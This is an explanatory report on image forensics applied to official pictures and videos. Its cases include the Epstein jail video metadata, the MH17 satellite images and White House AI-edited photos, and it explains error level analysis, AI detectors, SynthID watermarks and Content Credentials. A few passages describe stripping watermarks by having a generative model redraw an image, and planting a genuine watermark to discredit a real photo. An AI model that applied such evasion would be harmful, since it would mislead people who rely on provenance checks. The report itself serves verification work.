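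| Madsen, 25 September | Crowley, with a different face and clothes | Not among the differences listed |

The reports that named Crowley were right about who was there. Observers found her in the agency photograph, where the posted picture shows a woman with a different face and clothes. The claim that the new face is Harp's is based only on resemblance. Someone may have put it there on purpose, but a generative tool can also produce a chance likeness when it redraws a small background face.

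The evidence suggests that nobody erased the first ladies. Footage shows that Melania Trump and Peng Liyuan attended the welcome, but they may have been hidden from where the photographer stood. One user quoted by Raw Story counted three arms on Trump in the posted picture. Another replied that the extra arm was Melania's, that Peng was likewise standing behind Xi, and that both women were visible in other pictures.

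The arm is ambiguous evidence, because a tool that drew a new saluting arm might also have left Trump's real one in place. Madsen's comparison is stronger evidence that nobody removed the wives, because he noticed a missing glove and is unlikely to have overlooked a missing first lady. That conclusion still rests on a social media comment and what it left out, so it is less secure than the identification of Crowley. An agency photograph from the same angle and moment would show whether the wives were edited out or just hidden from view.

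The comparison could not show who edited the picture. Madsen wrote that it was unknown who had made the changes before Trump posted it, and IBTimes UK noted that no forensic analysis had established how they were made. According to The Jerusalem Post, neither Trump nor the White House had commented by 25 September.

### A false accusation against the White House

Two months earlier, a similar comparison had led people to the wrong conclusion. On 25 July 2026 an X user posted two pictures of Trump side by side. In one his skin was unnaturally smooth, and in the other he had wrinkles, bumps and light hair. The user wrote that the second was a photograph from the picture agency Getty and the first was "what the White House releases".

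The rough picture had already appeared online in a 23 July post commenting on Trump's speech the day before at a rally in Marietta, Georgia. Lead Stories' *Doctored Trump Pic Exaggerates Face Wrinkles, Adds Blemishes And Makes Him Paler* (2026) compared it with a Reuters photograph from the rally and found that someone had deepened the wrinkles, added bumps and lightened parts of the face. The supposed untouched original was therefore an edited Reuters photograph, not a Getty one.

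The smooth picture was an edit of the same Reuters photograph, according to Lead Stories' *Image Comparison Does NOT Show Real Photos Of Trump* (2026). Searches on Google Images, TinEye and Yandex found nothing linking it to the White House. The fact-checkers also found no match for either half of the comparison in the White House's gallery from the Georgia event. Snopes, another fact-checking site, also advised readers not to trust either image.

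Overlaying the two halves would probably have seemed to support the accusation. Both came from one exposure, so the pose and background should have matched while the skin differed, as in a genuine before-and-after pair. The fact-checkers found the error only because they traced each half separately to its source. Anyone who receives a ready-made comparison should do the same before looking at the differences, since the person who made it chose both pictures and wrote both labels.

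The failed searches do not rule out that the White House published the smooth picture, perhaps in a post it later deleted. But the accuser had offered no evidence that it did, and the part of the accusation that could be checked was wrong. The accusation was easy to believe because the White House had published the altered arrest photograph six months earlier.

People made this kind of mistake before generative AI became common. After Trump spoke at Tampa airport on 31 July 2020, social media users accused the White House of adding people to a picture of the crowd. Snopes' *Did the White House Alter Trump Rally Photos To Show More Attendees?* (2020) found that a social media user calling himself "Ludger" had altered an image shared by a Tampa Bay Times editor and presented the result as official White House material. The manipulation was clumsy, as PolitiFact noted, so anyone could see that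 the picture was false, but the accusers were wrong about who had made it.

### When there is no second picture

The photograph of the Princess of Wales and her three children that Kensington Palace released on 10 March 2024 shows how much investigators lose without a reference image. *Princess Kate's altered photo* (Putterman, 2024) reports that the Associated Press withdrew the picture within hours and that four other agencies soon followed. AP's editors had found that Princess Charlotte's left hand did not line up with the sleeve of her sweater. The next day the princess apologised and wrote that she sometimes experimented with editing. Forensic experts did not think AI had generated the picture, and a researcher at the University of Colorado Denver thought it was probably a composite of several photographs.

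The palace said that Prince William had taken the photograph at Windsor, and outsiders had no other picture of the sitting to compare it with. They could show that somebody had edited it, because the fault was visible in the picture itself, but not what any single frame had looked like. If it was a composite, overlaying the separate frames on it would have shown which face came from which frame, because different parts of a composite align with different exposures.

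Independent pictures are most likely to exist where reporters or bystanders are present, as at Xi's arrival, the Marietta rally and Levy Armstrong's arrest. They are much rarer in places like open water, where the institution may have the only camera. After the arrest photograph, Farid predicted that people would ask the White House why they should believe its pictures of Venezuelan drug boats. There may be no independent pictures to compare with those.

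## Reading metadata and compression traces in a released file

When no second picture of a scene exists, investigators can still examine the file that the institution released. The programs that wrote the file usually leave traces in it, as text stored alongside the picture and as regularities in the pixels.

### What a file can carry

Cameras and phones write EXIF data (Exchangeable Image File Format) into their photographs, including the device model, exposure settings, date and sometimes the location. Editing programs add XMP data (Extensible Metadata Platform), which can include the program's name, save times and identifiers for the earlier files the editor worked from. Video exported from an editing program can also contain a list of the source clips.

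On 21 July 2014, four days after the downing of flight MH17, Russia's defence ministry published satellite pictures of what it described as Ukrainian missile launchers. Bellingcat's *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense* (2015) lists metadata from two of them. The lists include Photoshop CS5, a size of 900 by 600 pixels, a quality setting of 75% and several long identifiers, but not the capture time, place or satellite.

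Those identifiers match a common format in which the first 16 characters encode a time, counted in steps of 100 nanoseconds from 15 October 1582. Decoding them dates the export of the first picture to 16:03:04 GMT on 21 July 2014 and the second to about 43 seconds later. The ministry's server received the files at 16:14:42 and 16:29:04. These times are consistent with each other, but they date only the export, and the satellite could have passed over Ukraine weeks earlier.

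Unlike Content Credentials, ordinary metadata carries no signature, so anyone can rewrite it with free software. An entry that embarrasses the publisher is therefore better evidence than one that helps it, since the publisher had no reason to add an embarrassing one. Even an embarrassing entry may prove little. The *Tutorial* on common analysis mistakes from FotoForensics, a free image-analysis site, points out that the name Photoshop in a file identifies a tool and not a motive. Someone may well use Photoshop only to shrink a picture for a website.

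### What uploading removes

The same guide warns that Facebook and Twitter (now X) resave pictures at low quality, and that the image host Imgur strips metadata. A screenshot is worse because it records the screen, not the file. Investigators can also destroy evidence when they upload a picture for analysis. According to FotoForensics' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the iPhone's standard browser strips all metadata from a picture and recompresses it during an upload, so the results reflect the browser's changes.

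A copy on the institution's own website is therefore usually more useful to investigators than the same picture in a social media post. The Russian satellite pictures came from the ministry's site, and the Epstein video discussed below came from the US Justice Department's. The White House arrest photograph and the Auckland guitar picture were posted on social media, which probably left outsiders with little metadata to read.

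Missing metadata is weak evidence of anything because many ordinary steps remove it. When the Russian ministry published a larger version of one satellite picture on 1 August 2014, Bellingcat called it unusual that an official picture had no capture time, place or creator attached, but an ordinary export for the web can remove these details.

### How JPEG compression works, and what repeated saving leaves behind

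Most photographs online are JPEG files. When a program saves one, it separates brightness from colour and divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It then describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from flat to finely striped. It divides the amount of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds the result to a whole number. The table usually has larger numbers for the fine patterns, which people hardly notice, so many of those amounts round to zero.

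The rounding loses information. Suppose a block contains 37 units of some pattern and the table number is 10. The program stores 4, because 3.7 rounds to 4, and anyone who opens the file gets back 40. Saving the picture again with the same table changes nothing, because 40 divided by 10 is exactly 4. If the second save uses 7 instead, the program stores 6 and the amount becomes 42.

Saving a picture twice with different tables leaves a pattern in the stored numbers. If the first save rounds every amount to a multiple of 10, and the second divides by 7 and rounds, then 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 become 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9. The numbers 2, 5 and 8 never occur, but they would in a photograph that had gone through only the second save. An analyst who finds such gaps can infer an earlier save, although small rounding errors in real pictures partly fill them.

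Editing can disturb this pattern in part of an image. A pasted object that never went through the first save has blocks without the gaps. An object cut from another JPEG may also keep its original 8-by-8 grid, which rarely lines up with the grid around it.

*Dual JPEG Compatibility* (2024) uses this arithmetic for a stricter test, searching for any set of stored numbers that could have produced a given block of pixels. If no such set exists, someone changed the block after compression. When nobody has recompressed the picture since the edit, the method finds every changed block and, if its assumptions hold, raises no false positives. After another save, some changed blocks pass the test, and the method remains very accurate only when the second compression is weaker than the first. But official images often get light compression on export and then heavier compression when uploaded to social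 media.

### Error level analysis

Error level analysis is a much simpler technique, and amateurs use it a great deal. Neal Krawetz, who founded FotoForensics, introduced it in a 2007 talk, according to *Basics of Image Forensics* (2025). The software resaves the picture as a JPEG at a chosen quality, subtracts the new copy from the old one and maps the difference. Black areas did not change in the resave, and bright areas changed a lot.

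In the example above, material already saved at 10 stays at 40 when the software repeats that save, while new material at 37 changes by 3. A recently added object should therefore look brighter than its surroundings on the map. In practice the contrast is smaller, because the editor has to save the finished picture, and that save also rounds the new material. Each further save darkens the whole map, until nothing is visible.

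Many harmless things also make an area bright or dark. FotoForensics' *Tutorial* on error level analysis warns that in untouched photographs high-contrast edges look bright and plain surfaces such as a blue sky look dark, so an analyst should compare edges with edges and surfaces with surfaces. Shrinking a picture can brighten its edges, and so can saving it in Photoshop, which sharpens them automatically. An object pasted from a lower-quality picture can look darker than its surroundings. A white line around someone's hair could come from a pasted head, selective sharpening or dark hair against a pale wall, and the map is the same in each case.

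Error level analysis has performed poorly in tests. *On the Effectiveness of Image Manipulation Detection* (VidalMata, Saboia and colleagues, 2023) tested it on two collections of photographs that expert editors had altered by hand. The paper measured AUC, the probability that a method scores an altered pixel higher than an unaltered one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Error level analysis reached 56% on one collection and 54% on the other, while the best of the ten methods tested, a neural network, reached only 68%. In the first collection, the editors had changed about 6% of the pixels in a typical picture, but error level analysis marked 67.7% of pixels as altered before any confidence cut-off was applied.

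More elaborate versions do better on some edits. *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis* (Mandala, 2026) combined error levels at seven quality settings with several other measurements. The AUC was 0.708 on pictures containing material from another photograph and 0.499 on pictures where one part had been copied over another. The second result fits the theory, since the copied patch has the same compression history as its surroundings. Mandala describes the method as a screening tool for one kind of trace, not as a general detector.

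Generative editing probably makes error level analysis even weaker. When a chatbot's image tool redraws the whole picture, no older region remains for the edit to stand out against. A small AI-generated patch pasted into an otherwise untouched photograph is easier to detect, at least until someone uploads the result to social media. The European Broadcasting Union's *Unmasking image manipulation with EXIF data & ELA* still teaches the technique to journalists, alongside EXIF data. Error level analysis can suggest where to look more closely, but the maps it produces are too weak to publish as proof.

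### The "full raw" Epstein video

The financier Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender, died in a New York jail in August 2019 while awaiting trial. In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice and the FBI released a memo concluding that he had killed himself. The memo relied partly on video from a camera in the common area outside his tier of cells. Officials believed the camera would have recorded anyone entering the tier. The government published nearly 11 hours of this video as "full raw" footage.

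WIRED gave the file to two independent forensics experts, who examined its EXIF and XMP metadata. PetaPixel's *Metadata Reveals Epstein Security Video Was Edited, Wired Finds* (2025) reports that they found traces specific to Adobe Premiere Pro, a professional video editor. WIRED concluded that somebody had assembled the file from at least two source clips and saved it several times before exporting it, according to The Daily Beast. Garrett Discovery, a forensics firm that separately examined the public file, also found a reference to a Premiere project and the path of a temporary folder on a Windows computer.

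According to The Independent's *Jeffrey Epstein ‘raw’ prison video had nearly 3 minutes cut out*, a second WIRED article reported that one source clip was about 2 minutes and 53 seconds longer than the part used in the released video. Mediaite's *Nearly 3 Minutes Cut From Jeffrey Epstein Prison Video* puts the cut at 11:58:58 p.m. on the video's clock, which jumps to midnight shortly afterward. Viewers had already noticed the jump, and Attorney General Pam Bondi had said that the jail's recording system lost a minute every night when it reset.

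The experts could not tell exactly what had changed, and WIRED wrote that the metadata "does not prove deceptive manipulation", in a passage quoted by The Western Journal. Somebody might only have joined two clips for publication. Nobody outside the government knew what the trimmed part showed. According to The Independent, Hany Farid said a court would not accept the footage as evidence and asked why the aspect ratio suddenly changed.

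CBS News examined the picture as well as the metadata that month. A cursor and a menu visible on screen suggested that somebody had recorded the footage from a monitor instead of exporting it from the recorder. Jim Stafford, a video forensics expert, found that the file dated from 23 May 2025 and was probably a screen capture. A more serious problem, unrelated to editing, was that the network found the camera showed only a sliver of the staircase to Epstein's tier. Stafford and four other experts said that someone could have reached the stairs unseen. The footage could therefore not support the officials' claim about it, even if it was unaltered.

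In September 2025 a congressional committee published a longer version that included the missing minute. CBS News' *What the "missing minute" in the Jeffrey Epstein jail video shows* reports that a man, probably a staff member ending his shift, walks away from the guard desk and off screen. No intruder appears and nothing unusual happens, but the minute's existence contradicted Bondi's explanation.

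The new files had no metadata, so outsiders could not examine their history as they had with the first release. They also looked worse, at 352 by 240 pixels and 4 frames a second, compared with 1920 by 1080 pixels and about 30 frames a second in the FBI's version. The FBI's higher figures probably came from the screen recording, not the jail's camera, so they don't show that its version was closer to the original.

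The explanation for the edits came out in 2026, in documents the government released about the Epstein case. One was an overview of the video's production, written by an FBI section chief in July 2025 and described in CBS News' *Mystery of the missing minute from Epstein jail video solved*. Nearly every trace that outsiders had found turned out to be real.

| Trace in the released video | FBI section chief's account |
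|---|---|
| Premiere Pro metadata and two source clips | The recorder held the night in two files, and a specialist merged recordings of them in Premiere |
| Cursor and menu on screen | An agent re-recorded the footage with a screen-capture tool on 21 May 2025 |
| One clip 2 minutes 53 seconds longer than the part used | The specialist trimmed "padding", extra recording at the end of a screen capture |
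| Change in the picture's shape at midnight | The specialist adjusted it to look more natural |
| Jump from 11:58:58 to midnight | The capture missed 62 seconds, for reasons nobody confirmed |

The FBI had taken this route because it no longer had its master copy. An agent had obtained permission to destroy it in June 2024 because it was "no longer pertinent". Bondi's claim about a nightly reset apparently began as a specialist's theory that the recorder needed time to write its files. The specialist had been unable to test it, and the security-system experts CBS News consulted found the theory implausible.

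WIRED noted that the padding was in the first clip, which ended at 11:58:58, so the extra 2 minutes and 53 seconds would seem to overlap the start of the second clip. The padding would show nothing of interest if the player had simply reached the end of its file, but the metadata gives only the padding's length.

The FBI edited the video conventionally, using a screen recorder, a format converter and a video editor, and no analysis or document showed any use of AI. The outsiders were right about how the file was made, and most were sensibly cautious about why. The government could have avoided much of the suspicion by calling the video a screen recording from the start.

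### The MH17 satellite pictures

The Russian satellite pictures caused a longer argument, because Bellingcat based its conclusions on several methods of very different quality. MH17 had crashed on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The Russian ministry argued that Ukrainian Buk missiles had been in position to shoot it down. One of its pictures, dated the day of the crash, showed a Ukrainian base with a Buk launcher missing from its usual place. Another with the same date showed two launchers in a field further south.

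In a May 2015 report, Bellingcat said the ministry had falsified the dates and altered the pictures in Photoshop. The metadata showed that Photoshop had processed both files, but this was to be expected because they were presentation slides with added labels. The claim of deceptive alteration depended mainly on error level analysis, which Bellingcat ran on the FotoForensics website. In the picture of the base, a cloud on the right had a different error level from the ground beside it. A similar cloud in a Google Earth picture did not, and Bellingcat concluded that the ministry's cloud had very probably been added later. In the picture of the field, the squares around the vehicles were brighter than the soil.

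The pictures were poorly suited to the technique. They were small, had been saved in Photoshop at 75% quality and carried labels, and FotoForensics warns that plain pale areas look different from detailed ones. A single comparison cloud from a file with a different history is a weak control. Krawetz publicly objected to how his tool was used. World Beyond War's *Will NYT Retract Latest Anti-Russian ‘Fraud’?* quotes him as writing that Bellingcat "used it wrong", and his first complaint was that Bellingcat had ignored the quality of the pictures. The article has an obvious political purpose, but Krawetz's technical objection is sound and agrees with the advice on his own site.

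The arms-control researchers Dill, Lewis and colleagues repeated the work in 2016 with Tungstène, a more sophisticated forensic package. Several of its filters, which measure noise as well as compression, picked out the same areas of the base picture. The researchers concluded that someone had almost certainly altered or added the cloud on the left, and had more than likely altered the one on the right. In the other picture, the noise around the launchers was more like the noise in the added labels than the noise in the field.

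Krawetz rejected this analysis too. Parry's *‘Fraud’ Alleged in NYT’s MH-17 Report* (2016) quotes him calling it "outright fraud", and World Beyond War reports that he and other experts thought adding a text box and resaving the pictures could explain the anomalies. "Fraud" seems unfair to a group that published its filter settings and acknowledged how poor the files were. But the objection has some force for the launchers, because the ministry said it had blurred the field to hide the satellite's resolution, and blurring the ground while leaving the vehicles sharp could produce much the same mismatch. Dill and colleagues accepted that the changes might range from sharpening the launchers to adding them.

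The evidence about the dates comes from comparing the pictures with other satellite images, not from compression. Bellingcat had already compared the pictures with dated Google Earth images and noted, for example, that a pool of liquid under a parked vehicle at the base was smaller in the ministry's picture than in an image from 19 June. It then used donations from readers to buy a commercial satellite picture of the base taken at 11:08 a.m. on 17 July 2014, within 36 minutes of the time on the ministry's picture in either of the two time zones the ministry might have used.

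Bellingcat's *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* (2015) shows the launcher in its usual place in the purchased picture. Other vehicles stand in different positions from those in the ministry's pictures, and worn patches in the grass are absent. The ministry's pictures match Google Earth images from late May and June. Grass and parked vehicles do not change that much in half an hour, so the conclusion that the ministry misdated its pictures of the base is secure regardless of what the clouds show.

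Bellingcat also ruled out an honest mistake because the ministry later insisted that the dates were accurate. That reasoning is weaker, since institutions often repeat their errors when challenged. The ministry presented two of the pictures as a before-and-after pair from 14 and 17 July, although both dated from about a month earlier, and this is better evidence of intent. A clerical error would have had to affect both pictures and happen to support the ministry's argument.

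The purchased picture covered only the base. For the field with the two launchers, Bellingcat relied on soil marks, which suggested a date before 15 July. Some separate support comes from geometry. A comment below the article by Dill and colleagues quotes Marco Langbroek, who testified to the Dutch parliament on the question. He calculated that a satellite over the region at the stated time could have seen the field only at a slant, and that the launchers did not appear to fit that angle. This favours the theory that someone pasted the launchers in, but it is hard to be certain from a low-resolution slide. Dill and colleagues urged Russia to give the unaltered pictures to the international team investigating the crash, so that independent experts could check them.

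## AI detectors and watermarks

Fact-checkers can also run an official image through software that checks whether AI made or edited it. The programs are trained detectors, watermark checkers and Content Credentials readers, and a positive or negative result means something different for each.

### How a trained detector works

Developers build a detector by training a neural network on many labelled camera photographs and AI-generated pictures to tell the two groups apart. The network learns whatever differences separate them. For example, camera sensors leave faint noise across the frame, while many image generators build a small compressed version of a picture and then enlarge it, which can leave faint regular patterns. The network gives each new picture a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the tool reports the picture as AI-generated if the score is above a cut-off the developers chose.

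A detector score of 0.9 means that the picture resembles the AI pictures in the training set much more than the photographs, not that there is a 90% chance that AI made it. The detector may also have learned a difference that has nothing to do with AI. If all the training photographs were JPEG files and the AI pictures were not, it could do well in the developers' own tests by recognising JPEG compression. It would then fail on social media, where most pictures are JPEGs.

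Recompressing an image makes detection harder even for a well-trained network, because it removes much of the fine detail the network relies on. Developers can prepare the network by compressing and shrinking its training images, but this mainly helps with the kinds of damage they anticipated.

In the summer of 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia introduced a video detector that scores each frame and the whole clip. Nvidia describes the traces it looks for as resilient to compression. The European Broadcasting Union's survey of new tools, EBU (2026), reports mixed results with the demonstration version. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) write in *SynthID-Image* that an earlier image detector from OpenAI seemed "rather fragile under certain transformations". They work on a rival method at Google DeepMind, so they are not neutral.

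### Why hybrid images are hard to detect

Henk van Ess, a trainer and tool builder, considers hybrids the hardest fakes to spot. He described them to Columbia Journalism Review as photographs that are 99% real with 1% changed. In a photograph of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels, 1% is a patch of about 173 by 173 pixels. Some detectors first shrink every picture to a standard size, often 224 by 224 pixels, which reduces the patch to about 22 by 22 pixels and removes most of its fine detail.

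A detector can examine the picture in tiles instead, but each tile adds another chance of a false positive. Suppose it divides each photograph into 100 tiles and wrongly flags 1% of unaltered tiles. If the errors are independent, it will flag at least one tile in 63% of unaltered photographs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). To flag only 5% of unaltered photographs, it could wrongly flag no more than about one unaltered tile in 2,000, and a cut-off that strict would miss more altered tiles. Errors in neighbouring tiles tend to occur together, so the true figures would be less extreme, but the trade-off would remain.

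VidalMata and colleagues tested detection methods on local edits made by experts, and even the best method did only moderately better than guessing.

A hybrid can also contain no camera pixels, because a chatbot asked to make a change may redraw the whole picture. A detector is more likely to catch such a file than a photograph with a small pasted patch, but its result doesn't show which part of the scene differs from the original photograph.

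### How SynthID marks a picture

SynthID is Google DeepMind's watermark for AI-generated content. As Gowal and colleagues describe it, Google's AI tool first generates a picture, and a neural network called the encoder then changes its pixels very slightly. Another network, the decoder, reads a picture and returns a score for the presence of the mark. DeepMind trains the two together to solve

minimise E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ]  subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

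Here x is a picture, f is the encoder, g is the decoder, τ is a randomly chosen everyday change, such as a crop or a filter, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the decoder for missing a marked picture, and the second for detecting a mark where there is none. The condition on the right limits how different the marked picture may look from the original. Raising ε would make the mark easier to read but also easier to see. To check that the mark was invisible, team members compared marked and unmarked copies side by side, aiming for a version in which they picked the marked one only about half the time.

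An older and simpler type of watermark shows how such a faint change can survive. It slightly brightens some pixels and darkens others, following a secret pattern of pluses and minuses. The checker multiplies each pixel by its plus or minus and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture, the products mostly cancel, leaving a random total of about σ√N, where N is the number of pixels and σ is the typical variation in brightness. In a marked picture, each pixel also adds a, the size of the brightness change, for an extra total of N·a. This extra total is about a√N/σ times as large as the random one.

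For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with σ at 20 and an average change of half a level on the usual 256-level brightness scale, the ratio is 0.5 × 512 / 20, or 12.8, which chance would practically never produce. If the picture is cropped to a tenth of its pixels, the ratio is still about 4. But if the marked material covers only a 1% patch of a real photograph, the ratio is 1.3 even when the checker knows exactly where to look, and chance produces a value that high about one time in ten.

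SynthID's pattern is learned in training and depends on the picture, so these numbers do not apply to it, but small patches also hold less of its signal. Gowal and colleagues list partly marked content among the problems that need more work. According to *SynthID Detector*, Google's 2025 announcement of its checking site, the site highlights the parts of a file more likely to have the mark, which should help with larger patches.

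The mark also contains a short message, 136 bits long in the version that DeepMind tested for outside partners. The message lets a checker distinguish one company's pictures from another's, which became important in 2026, when other AI companies adopted the system. *SynthID-Image* put the number of marked images and video frames at more than ten billion in October 2025. A year later Google reported more than 180 billion marked pieces of content, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Google opened the checking site to everyone on 7 October 2026, according to Simons' *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (2026). The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company.

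### How reliable the watermark is

DeepMind tested the partner version of SynthID on 10,000 ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. The researchers marked the photographs and applied 30 kinds of change, including crops, rotations, filters, added text and compression. They set the detection cut-off to wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 1,000. When the strength of the changes was random, SynthID found its mark in 99.98% of marked pictures, and the best rival method found its own mark in 90.62%. At the most severe settings, the figures were 99.72% and 83.37%. Detection was hardest when several severe changes were combined, with rates of 98.06% for SynthID and 55.96% for the best rival.

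DeepMind took these measurements of its own product, using image changes that its researchers selected and simulated. They did not collect watermarked pictures that had passed through X or Facebook, so the test does not directly measure performance on circulated images. The EBU survey warns that heavy compression or substantial editing could defeat the check. It also reports that SynthID failed to detect the watermark when somebody photographed a screen displaying a Google AI picture.

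Some people also try to remove the watermark deliberately. Gowal and colleagues discuss attacks that may do this by having another generative model redraw the picture. They tested SynthID against weak versions of this attack but consider perfect security impossible.

Attackers may also want a false positive. Gowal and colleagues discuss forging watermarks, but someone who wants to discredit a genuine police photograph may not need to forge one. They could ask a chatbot to make a trivial change, let it add its real watermark, and post the result as the police's picture. Investigators should therefore check a copy downloaded from the institution's own account, not one that a critic supplies.

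A negative SynthID result is weak evidence because the check covers only participating tools. According to *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* (2026), many publicly available models do not add the mark. Conventional photo software does not have to add one, and images OpenAI generated before adopting SynthID also lack it. Meta uses its own watermark and checker. Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's tool missed some of the company's own AI images after cropping, according to the EBU survey. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping might destroy the signal.

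### How Content Credentials work

A camera or editing program that supports the C2PA standard records details in the file, such as the device, the time and the editing steps. It also calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if the picture changes at all. It then signs the details and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, then recalculate the hash and compare it with the recorded one. If both checks succeed, the file has not changed since the key's holder signed it. A program that edits the picture can add a new signed record that refers to the earlier one, so a reader can follow the history back to the camera.

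For official images, signed records are potentially the best of the three methods because they show the processing history directly. But the signature only guarantees who made the record. A camera will sign a photograph of a screen, and a signed list of edits includes only the edits that the software recorded. Anyone can create a signing key, so the reader also has to decide whether to trust the signer.

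Few pictures come with a complete provenance record. Content Credentials are metadata, so uploading a picture can strip them, and cameras have only recently begun to sign pictures. daily.dev, summarising a Google announcement, describes the Pixel 10 as the first smartphone to sign pictures natively.

Metadata that survives in a publisher's own image file can show that the image is AI-generated. On 29 June 2026 the White House posted an image of a golden eagle on the Truman Balcony and called the eagle a gift to the building for the country's 250th birthday year. Henderson (2026) reported in *Metadata reveals Trump post about 'golden gift' to US* that the file's metadata showed the image was AI-generated.

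| Method | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | The pixels resemble the AI pictures in the training set | The network saw no strong resemblance, perhaps because of compression, a small edit or an unfamiliar tool |
| SynthID | The picture, or part of it, very probably passed through a participating AI tool | The checker could read no mark, perhaps because the editor used another tool |
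| Content Credentials | The signer made this record, and the file has not changed since | Nobody attached a record, or an upload removed it |

### How many flagged images are really altered

Even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms if altered images are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that public bodies publish 10,000 images, of which 2% are altered, and that a detector catches 90% of the altered images and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 180 altered images and 490 unaltered ones.

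| | Altered | Unaltered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged images, about 27%, are altered. False positives outnumber correct flags because there are 49 times as many unaltered images as altered ones. The negative results are more trustworthy, since only 20 of the 9,330 unflagged images, or 0.2%, are altered.

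The same sum is quicker in odds:

odds after the result = odds before × (share of altered images flagged ÷ share of unaltered images flagged)

The odds start at 1 to 49. The detector multiplies them by 18 (0.90/0.05), giving odds of 18 to 49, or a probability of about 27%.

The odds that a picture is fake before it is tested depend on which pictures people choose to check. Hany Farid, a forensics researcher at Berkeley, estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. In a collection like that, 95% of the pictures flagged by the same detector would be fake. Official images that have already drawn complaints probably fall somewhere in between. If a fifth of them were altered, 82% of those flagged would be altered.

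A second, independent finding makes it much more likely that a flagged image has been altered. Suppose another method has the same error rates as the first detector but makes its mistakes independently. It would also flag 162 of the 180 altered images and only about 25 of the 490 unaltered ones, so 87% of the images flagged by both methods would be altered.

Two detectors trained on similar data won't provide that improvement, because both are likely to misjudge the same unusual real photographs, such as heavily smoothed night shots. Suppose the second detector flags 95% of the altered images that the first one caught, but also repeats half of its false positives. That leaves 171 altered and 245 unaltered images, so the proportion of flagged images that are altered rises only from 27% to 41%. If a fact-checker runs a picture through five similar websites and they all agree, that may be little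 stronger evidence than one website's result.

Two watermark checkers can also detect the same mark. Google's site now reads the marks in OpenAI's pictures, so positive results from both companies' checkers may not be independent evidence.

In September 2026, pictures spread of Trump kissing his aide Natalie Harp on a golf course. Nover and Waldvogel (2026), in *Images of Trump kissing Natalie Harp went viral. They're AI-generated fakes*, checked them with tools from OpenAI and Google and also pointed to distorted hands, one with six fingers. A sixth finger supports a detector result much better than a second detector does, because a person can see it without relying on pixel statistics. The visual evidence is less independent of the detector if the person looks for faults only after the detector has flagged the picture, since people who expect a fake may find oddities in a real photograph.

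In the same example, suppose half of the 200 altered images came from participating tools and the watermark checker performs as it did in DeepMind's test. It would flag about 100 altered images and 10 unaltered ones, so about 91% of its positive results would be correct. But it would miss the other 100 altered images, so a negative result would only reduce the chance of alteration from 2% to 1%.

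Van Ess told Columbia Journalism Review that an investigator needs a detective as well as a detector, and that relying on either alone will probably fail. He builds detectors, so he has some interest in their success. But detective work, such as finding a witness or an earlier copy of the image, seldom goes wrong for the same reasons as a neural network, so using both should catch more errors.

Verification software increasingly combines AI detection with open-source investigation tools. Milner, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification*, describe a browser extension with more than 140,000 users. For an image, it may recommend AI detection alongside metadata, geolocation and Content Credentials tools, and it searches a database of fakes that fact-checkers have already exposed.

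### Watermark results for two White House pictures

The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* covered the version of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest photograph that showed her weeping. Google's SynthID tool first indicated that somebody had used Google's AI to alter the picture. Further tests at Google's request gave inconsistent results, and in one the tool identified the picture as authentic. Google told the reporters it was looking into the mismatch but did not answer their follow-up questions. Two days after publication, The Intercept revised the article and its headline.

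A decoder should normally return the same score for the same file, so the tests may have used different copies of the picture or different versions of the software. A chatbot may also have garbled the result, because the public then accessed the check through products such as Google's Gemini chatbot. If the score was close to the cut-off, slight recompression could also have changed the result. Gowal and colleagues describe a way for a checker to abstain in such cases, which would have been more useful here than a confident answer.

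Whatever made the test results inconsistent, it was wrong to call the picture "authentic". A missing watermark does not prove that a picture is authentic, and comparison with the version on Kristi Noem's account had already shown that this one was not. The inconsistency affected only the claim that the editor had used a Google tool.

The other picture was among photographs of White House restoration work that Trump posted on Truth Social in October 2026. One pair showed a column before and after restoration. gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026) summarizes a report by The Verge that Google's tool had flagged the photo of the restored column as "made or edited with OpenAI". The summary is dated 15 October, eight days after Google opened its checking site to the public.

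Reddit users had noticed that the restored column had a different number of steps on each side, and that neither number matched the earlier picture. A second finding like this strengthens a positive result because counting steps does not depend on a watermark. Vlasák (2026) also attributed the restored picture largely to AI in *Trump se chlubil restaurátorskou prací na Bílém domě, nejvíce odpracovala umělá inteligence*, an article on a Czech technology site.

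The evidence shows that the restored picture is unreliable, but not how it was made. Somebody may have asked ChatGPT to turn the first photograph into a picture of the finished column, or cleaned up a real photograph of the finished work. The two pictures have a very similar camera angle and fine detail, which suggests that one came from the other. An overlay like the one Farid made of the arrest photographs could test this. Neither the watermark nor the steps show whether workers restored the column, but a visitor's photograph of it could.

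### A watermark from a privacy edit

A correct positive result can mislead, as with Ro Khanna's football snapshot, in which an AI tool had blurred some family photographs. Lead Stories used OpenAI's own checker to find the SynthID watermark. Khanna replied to people who had doubted a detail of the room, "And yes the vent is really like that." Hive Moderation, a commercial detector, rated his second version, with the family photographs blocked out, as unlikely to contain AI-generated content.

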